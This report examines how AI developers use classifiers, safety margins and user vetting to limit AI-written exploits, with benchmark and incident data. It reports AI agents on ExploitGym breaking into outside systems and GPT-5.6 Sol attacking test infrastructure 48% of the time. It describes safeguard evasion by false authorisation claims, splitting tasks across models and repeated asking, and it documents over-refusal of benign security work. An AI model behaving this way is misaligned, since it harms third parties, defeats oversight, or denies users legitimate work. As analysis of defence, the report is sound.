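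The last request shows that even a "prohibited" category can depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, from July 2026, let vetting lift blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited uses. The October scheme lets approved red teams imitate real adversaries and develop offensive tools, which often involves evasion. It still bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level, but its list of bans doesn't include evasion. Because the list is incomplete, this doesn't prove that Anthropic now allows evasion, though the boundary seems to have moved for some users.

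### Whether the text of a request is enough

The wording of a request may do little to show whether exploit code is meant for testing or attack. In a published example, OpenAI asked several models for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with its usual safeguards and under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers through Daybreak Red, answered. The request was the same each time and included no owner, target or purpose, but OpenAI had decided how much to trust the user before the model received it. Across a wider set of advanced requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while Sol completed 1.5% by default and 2% under Daybreak Blue.

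The limits of classifiers already give two reasons not to rely on the text of a request to tell testing from attack. A thief can type the same request as a tester, and can split an attack into pieces, even across rival companies' models. For example, someone could ask one model to explain the over-reading bug, another for a test message, and a third for a program that searches text for passwords, which an office might use to check its own files. Each answer would look harmless, and no developer would see the whole attack.

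Hackers have used both methods in a real campaign. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to automate espionage, as SC Media noted the following month. By Anthropic's account, the hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and they broke the attack into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

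Anthropic eventually caught the campaign after noticing suspicious activity and investigating it. This supports the opposing argument that developers can learn a lot by looking beyond a single request. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that detecting malicious intent in cybersecurity is very difficult, but it suggests looking at who is asking, what kind of target they have, and whether the help would get them past one of the hardest steps of an attack. It also gives the example of a user who sends many queries in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts to chain exploits together and for large-scale vulnerability research.

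Splitting up the job also has a drawback for the attacker, who still needs the parts that distinguish an attack from a test, such as evasion and data theft. Asking the model for them gives the developer a chance to notice, and writing them without help means the model has contributed less. But attackers can also get these parts from a model with weaker safeguards, so the developer with the best model may see only the requests that look most like ordinary testing.

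A claim of authorisation is weak evidence because anyone can make one. As an invented example, if one in every 1,000 people asking for an exploit is an attacker, and 90% of attackers but only half of honest people say they have permission, then about 1.8 in 1,000 of the people who claim permission are attackers. The claim would make a user slightly more likely to be an attacker. Real numbers could give the opposite result, but if claiming permission started to unlock exploits, attackers would learn to do it every time.

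A pattern of behaviour can be much stronger evidence. If one user in 1,000 is still an attacker, and 20% of attackers but only 0.1% of honest users run code against live machines belonging to many unrelated owners, then about 17% of users with this pattern would be attackers, compared with 0.1% of all users. That is easily enough to justify a closer look. But five out of six of the flagged users would be innocent, perhaps because they work for firms with many clients, so a developer that banned them all automatically would mostly ban testers.

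## Measuring what AI-written exploits add for attackers and defenders

Whether refusing to write an exploit protects anyone depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. A controlled trial can measure this directly by having one group attempt a hacking task with the model and another attempt it with search engines and ordinary tools, then comparing the results. The Frontier Model Forum lists such trials among its evaluation methods, but automated tests are easier to repeat for every new model. Those tests mostly measure what a model can do alone, so readers have to work out for themselves how much it adds to existing tools.

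### Exploiting known flaws

In the simplest automated test, a model receives a description of a real, already patched vulnerability and must write an exploit for it. The CyberGym benchmark does this with 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. To pass, the model's code must crash the flawed version of the program but not the patched one, which is the same check an engineer would use to test a patch.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of about fifteen cyber benchmarks by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that even a much better model could hardly score higher. About 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so the real maximum is below 100%. The model also only has to crash the program, not control it.

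Two harder benchmarks appeared in May 2026. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models get credit for up to 16 steps towards arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners in April, achieved this on 18 bugs. None of the eight public models achieved it on any bug, though the best of them, GPT-5.5, came close on one.

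*ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and counts an exploit as successful only if it achieves code execution. With two hours per flaw and the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution at all, so scores out of 898 understate how often the models succeed when success is possible.

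By September, ExploitBench was saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models might have read about the benchmark's bugs during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%.

Memory of the old bugs probably explains part of the drop, although the newer bugs may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the old benchmark made Sol look much closer to Astra than it was. Twenty bugs in one piece of software is a small sample, but the new version is better evidence of what happens in the days after a flaw becomes public, when attackers try to exploit it before people install the patch.

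Benchmarks of this kind leave out the work of finding the flaw and choosing a target. A model can also score well by cheating. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then used the benchmark's hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that Sol did this 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. So testers have to check how a model got its answer. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to confirm that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

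### Finding unknown flaws

Epoch AI found much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview had improved at writing exploits than at finding vulnerabilities. It combined benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It had to rely on less direct evidence for finding vulnerabilities.

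Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities with CVE numbers was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview's release. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. If companies suddenly spend far more on searching, they will find more flaws even with an older model.

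The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) compares models more fairly by giving each one the same supporting software and asking it to rediscover six of the flaws.

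Exploit writing also helps defenders. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which show whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could chain minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. A benchmark that only counts successful exploits doesn't measure the time this saves people. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index explicitly measures defence.

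The best public test of discovery since then is FrontierCyber, which the security company Irregular ran on Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. It gives the model a goal, such as running code on a current, off-the-shelf product, without planting a flaw or prescribing a route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it.

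Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but the results matched its predictions only loosely. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than the easy ones. So a claim that a model can do "hard" hacking tasks may reflect human expectations more than the model's ability. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, called Elite.

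Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, systems with strong, up-to-date defences. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently; the Frontier Model Forum says there is little consensus on what counts as security best practice. The results could also differ because experts led OpenAI's tests and chose the targets and tools.

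### Attacking a whole network

An exploit is only one part of most break-ins, so testers also use simulated networks called cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. It reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

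Those networks had weak defences and a route that AISI had planted. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. The model starts with a connection to a fictional company's network but no login, and must recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The model's median run took far longer than the five hours in that headline.

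Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median as 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. These are roughly the costs of a success, because no completed run failed. For a less reliable model, the cost of each failure matters too:

Expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If a model's attempts cost $168 each and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $1,680. This formula leaves out the attacker's biggest risk, which is that a failed attempt on a real network may alert its defenders. In a laboratory, a failed attempt uses only computing time. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms.

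AISI lists other reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the network easier to attack than AISI intended. These problems weaken the claim that Astra could take over a well-defended company, but they do less to explain why Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed.

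The gap between the two models varies a lot from test to test.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit older V8 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real products with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
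| CyScenarioBench | Complete a multi-stage attack | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy | Take over a hardened network | No runs | Every completed run |

Astra's advantage is largest on recent flaws and long attacks. It hardly improved at evasion, which is one of the clearest differences between an attack and a test. An attacker who used Astra to write a better exploit might therefore be no better at hiding it.

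### Comparisons with experts

AISI also has a set of short tasks that it grades by the experience a person would need to solve them. The top level, expert, typically requires more than ten years. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in the spring GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had solved 52.4%. The tasks are self-contained puzzles with checkable answers, and solving those is only part of an expert's job. A criminal also has to decide whom to attack and what to do when information is incomplete.

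Models can also be compared with people by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier was 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend predicted.

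None of these comparisons shows how much a model helps a beginner. AISI did not measure that for Zero Energy, and acknowledged that a person steering the model could improve its results. The gain could be greatest for people with intermediate skills, who can check the model's work but couldn't have done it themselves.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models matter more than most alternatives because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in summer 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

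The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from the range The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November. The US government's testers at CAISI reached a similar result in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the model's cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

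Open-weight models can also be very cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. The lower price doesn't help on hard tasks that the cheap model never solves, however many attempts it makes.

If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating this way. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, and AISI's figures don't show whether open-weight developers can repeat them on the same schedule.

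### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers can use AI without getting it to write an exploit. A phishing email works by fooling a person, so a more convincing one isn't evidence of better exploits. A program that tries an old exploit on thousands of servers adds speed and scale, but a skilled person could do the same work slowly. To show that AI helped with exploit writing, investigators would need evidence that the model produced code the attacker couldn't have got otherwise.

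The clearest case so far of AI-assisted exploit writing is the zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is better evidence of automation than of exploit writing. Investigators may have missed many other cases, because they can rarely tell from exploit code who or what wrote it, and they usually can't see the attacker's conversations with a model.

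Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the broadest recent evidence. On November 24, 2026, it said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for red teams that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

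The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would typically have lacked. It thought the main changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Those changes can still do a lot of damage. In an invented example, a gang using only old exploits attacks 100 companies a month by hand and gets into 2% of them. If an AI agent lets it attack 5,000 a month with the same exploits and it gets into only 1%, the number of monthly victims rises from 2 to 50.

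Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had also warned that AI's danger didn't lie in new ways to attack. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts at that time had seen a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but no matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible, because attackers could be using AI more often while mostly exploiting weaknesses known for years. Horne also cited a gain for defenders, saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

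The NCSC's view of the strongest models is more alarming. It titled its response to the Zero Energy results *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). This is consistent with its account of the attacks in November, which mostly describes what criminals were doing with the models they could get.

### Is there still a gap worth guarding?

Some people argue that restricting a model is futile because attackers will use another one, and for ordinary exploits the evidence largely supports them. Much weaker models reproduced the results of Amazon's Fable 5 test, open-weight models are only months behind on AISI's tasks, and the attackers that the NCSC described didn't need anything new. A single developer can't do much about this. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in the spring while OpenAI sold unrestricted access to GPT-5.5, an attacker with one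 of AISI's expert-level tasks would have used GPT-5.5.

The argument is much weaker for the hardest tasks. In May, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the ExploitBench bugs, while no public model fully exploited any. In Anthropic's CyScenarioBench results, collected by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the attacks and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. This roughly indicates how much Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 hinders an attacker, who still gets help, but from a model that succeeds less than half as often.

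Gaps like these don't last. By September, Astra had reached 59% on the same benchmark, well above Mythos 5. So a restriction mainly delays attackers, and how much that helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. AISI describes the open-weight lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without safeguards. A six-month delay could matter a great deal to a company that installs patches within weeks, but it won't protect one that takes a year.

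The lack of novel attacks is also limited reassurance, because the NCSC's observations can't show what explains it. Attackers may not need better exploits because so many old weaknesses still work. In that case, guarding the strongest models does little good for now, and fixing the old weaknesses would do more. Another possible explanation is that the safeguards are keeping the strongest models away from most attackers.

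Testing the best open-weight models on Zero Energy and on the V8 flaws from June to August would be more informative. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's results on the newer flaws cover only Astra and Sol. If an open-weight model did nearly as well as Astra, restrictions on Astra would protect little. If it failed as completely as Sol did on Zero Energy, developers would have a good reason to keep restricting the most advanced exploit work.

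## Choosing between blocking requests and vetting users

A developer can restrict advanced exploit work by blocking requests based on their content, with the same rules for every user. It can also vet users by checking who they are, then allow those who pass to request more. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, and each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

### How the safety margin works

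A classifier in effect scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold the developer chooses. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, a plain request for an exploit might score 80, a request to look for flaws in some code 50, and a request to correct the spelling on a menu 5. With the threshold at 60, the classifier blocks only the request for an exploit. If the developer adds a 20-point safety margin by lowering the threshold to 40, the classifier also blocks the search for flaws, which is probably harmless.

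The margin catches some dangerous requests that the classifier scores too low, and it offers some protection against jailbreaks. If clever wording lowers the exploit request's score from 80 to 50, the request gets past a threshold of 60 but not one of 40. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to train a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic began training its cyber classifiers with examples of harmful conversations, added variations that mimic the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then kept adding attacks written by its own automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to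 long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because they make widespread abuse possible.

### Why most blocks fall on honest users

If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

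Now suppose the developer narrows the margin, so that the classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Honest requests blocked | 49,950 of 999,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 8.7% |

The wide margin stops 40 more malicious requests and 39,960 more honest ones, or 999 honest requests for each extra malicious one. If every wrongly blocked engineer loses ten minutes, stopping one more malicious request takes up about 167 hours of engineers' time, roughly a month of work for one person. That loss is worth accepting if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker can get the same code from another model a minute later. The right margin therefore depends on how much the model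 adds to other tools as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

### How often safeguards stop defensive work

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, including people who never mention security. If 3% of sessions were security work, the classifiers could have interrupted every one of them and still stayed under 5%.

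Some early users reported interruptions to work that Anthropic classes as benign. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks. In July, it-daily's *False Positives* described cases in which the system would look for unused lines of source code only after switching to Opus. Programmers working close to the hardware in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and ordinary programming terms such as "hook" and "unsafe", a keyword in Rust, could trigger a block. These anecdotes show that false alarms happened, but not how common they were.

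The classifiers probably cause most of these interruptions, because the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without the additional production safeguards, on sensitive but acceptable requests across 16 policy areas. The model refused none through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. However, the tests weren't specific to cybersecurity.

The same system card indicates how much the full set of safeguards blocks on purpose. The security firm Gray Swan asked Fable 5.1 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, using an automated attacker to try to get useful answers. The attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. The safeguards worked well against attack, but a professional who needed answers to the other 98 dual-use questions would presumably have done no better. OpenAI's defaults are similarly strict, since Astra rarely writes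 proofs of concept for ordinary users.

A block on Fable 5 disrupts users less than a flat refusal, since they still get an answer from Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a general benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Some of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

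### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time. Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which buyers get most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that people searching source code tend to be defenders, while attackers often have only the finished program. This rule is rough, because attackers can download the source code of any open-source project, and a hospital that wants to check software it has bought may have only the binary.

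Fable 5.1 may also help the engineer who needs to test a patch for the over-reading server. Gray Swan gave its attacker 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic says that its current policy permits this and that none of the results was a working exploit. Ordinary users now seem to be allowed to get inputs that trigger a flaw, but not exploits that use it. That distinction is hard to draw for the over-reading server, because the message that triggers the flaw is the whole exploit.

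To measure false alarms, Anthropic took cyber-related conversations with older Opus models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower safety margin. The grader applied Anthropic's policy, so a security team with a broader definition of defence would probably count more of the blocks as mistakes.

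Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing. A user who got both full reductions would have gone from 100 blocks to about 16.

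Part of the first reduction came from a rule change that allows some searches Anthropic used to block. Anthropic reports no increase in attacks getting past its classifiers, which would also reduce the number of blocks. In one of its tests, an AI attacker gets 400 calls to the model to achieve a goal such as encrypting a victim's files, and Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

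Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent the model over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions it did get an exploit by splitting the job into innocent pieces, such as fixes and tests for those fixes, and using a weaker model for the critical attack steps. A wider margin might have blocked those pieces, but it would also have blocked the same fixes and tests for everyone else.

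### The argument over the margin

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June, thinks the margin mainly slows defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. Attackers can avoid the interruptions by using open-weight and foreign models. She also thinks every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being placed under export controls too. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was already filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model during the June shutdown.

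Anthropic says it accepted the margin, and the additional false alarms that come with it, so that it could release Fable 5 widely and let everyone use the model's other abilities. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the alternative to Fable was Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos, so users who fall back to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time.

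This works well for most programmers but does little for a security team. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's own hacking tests that the company considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A team that mostly does such work therefore gets the weaker Opus 4.8 nearly all the time. When Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic recommended that such users choose the newer Opus 5 with vetted access.

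Moussouris's objection is strongest for ordinary bug-finding, which attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic in effect conceded this point when it opened source-code searches to everyone. The objection is weaker for exploits that only the best models can write. Blocking these exploits delays attackers, but it also delays defenders unless the developer can recognise who the defenders are. Moussouris doesn't want to remove every guardrail, and her main request, broad access for defenders as quickly as possible, is an argument for vetting.

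### What vetting adds

Vetting helps most when honest and malicious requests look the same. In another invented example, 10,000 people ask for an exploit in much the same words, and 100 of them are attackers. A classifier has to block nearly everyone or nearly no one. If a vetting scheme admits 80% of the testers and, because of false documents or stolen accounts, 2% of the attackers, then 7,920 testers and two attackers get exploits. No classifier threshold could separate the two groups that well. But 1,980 testers go without, and the two attackers who got in are probably more capable than most attackers.

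OpenAI was testing its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, by February 2026, according to Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity* (2026). According to Botcrawl, individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies apply through their OpenAI representative.

By May, the scheme had three levels of access, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The public got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with classifiers that blocked fewer requests, for work such as analysing malware and validating patches. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

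OpenAI showed the difference using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When OpenAI asked for a proof of concept, the public version of GPT-5.5 either flagged the request or offered a harmless substitute, such as a program that checks which version of React is installed. The version for vetted users built a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it. When OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit on a live web address, that version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the code.

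In that example, the middle level allowed an attack only on a test server, while the top level also allowed one on a live machine. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. OpenAI's later levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, divide the work similarly.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

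Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, which it launched on April 7, 2026. Techzine reports that it then added another 150 from more than 15 countries, in sectors including energy, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Google DeepMind's restricted release of 3.5 Flash Cyber is closer to Glasswing than to an open application process.

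Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from a much wider group. At first it relaxed the safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
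| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts evidence such as a testing firm's recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Glasswing members move into that tier and don't need new approval for current models.

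Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate permission, and the clients can't prompt the model themselves. Even the highest tier forbids denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users may still have requests blocked by mistake.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, and by default people may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let some others store the data in cloud systems they control. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models where it keeps no data or where customers use them through another company's platform.

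Companies may have reasons to dislike having their conversations stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". A tester's conversations may also describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would make the stored data valuable to thieves. But without records, a developer would have little chance of noticing that an approved user had started attacking strangers.

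### Sharing the results without the model

A developer can also give people the results of a powerful model without letting them prompt it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for enterprise customers, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. A person has to approve each patch. Customers don't need to join the Cyber Verification Program, and they can't ask the scanner to write an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products in the same way.

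Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, which seems right, since most tricks people use on chatbots depend on writing the prompt. Some risk remains, because an attacker could upload a stolen copy of another company's code and read the list of flaws. The restriction also means that honest engineers who doubt a suggested patch works can't ask the scanner for the message that would test it. They have to write it themselves or go to another model.

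### Who gets left out

Moussouris complained in July that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, and that those most in need of help would be left behind. Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. Unpaid open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can now apply for Defense Access, including Mythos, if they have a paid plan. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering regular free scans to open-source projects, and it is sending models and engineers to organisations that run power, water and transport systems. A separate fund provides $35 million in credits for open-source security.

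A gap remains in exploit development because individuals can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. A freelance tester has to join or form an organisation, which must confirm that it has background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. A bank probably has these already, but a three-person firm may not. A new firm may also have to wait a year before its registration is old enough. These rules are a sensible defence against fake companies, but they favour the large firms that already have the most security staff.

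### Stolen and borrowed access

A vetted account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to make accounts harder to steal. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on its strongest account protections, which resist phishing.

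Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on December 15. It is also phasing out long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model. Until then, keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most.

None of this stops an approved employee from lending or renting out an account. The limits on user numbers help a little, because an organisation with 75 named testers can notice odd behaviour more easily than one with thousands. But Anthropic relies on organisations to confirm for themselves that many of the security measures are in place, and a dishonest organisation could lie.

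Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The model may therefore do little to stop someone who steals an account and claims to be testing their own bank, which would leave monitoring as the main remaining defence.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Vetting also gives AI companies a lot of power over the security profession. Anthropic considers the kind of work an organisation does, whether it can confirm the organisation's identity, and the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible but leave room for judgement, so a company that tests both hospitals and army networks might count as a defender at one AI developer and not at another.

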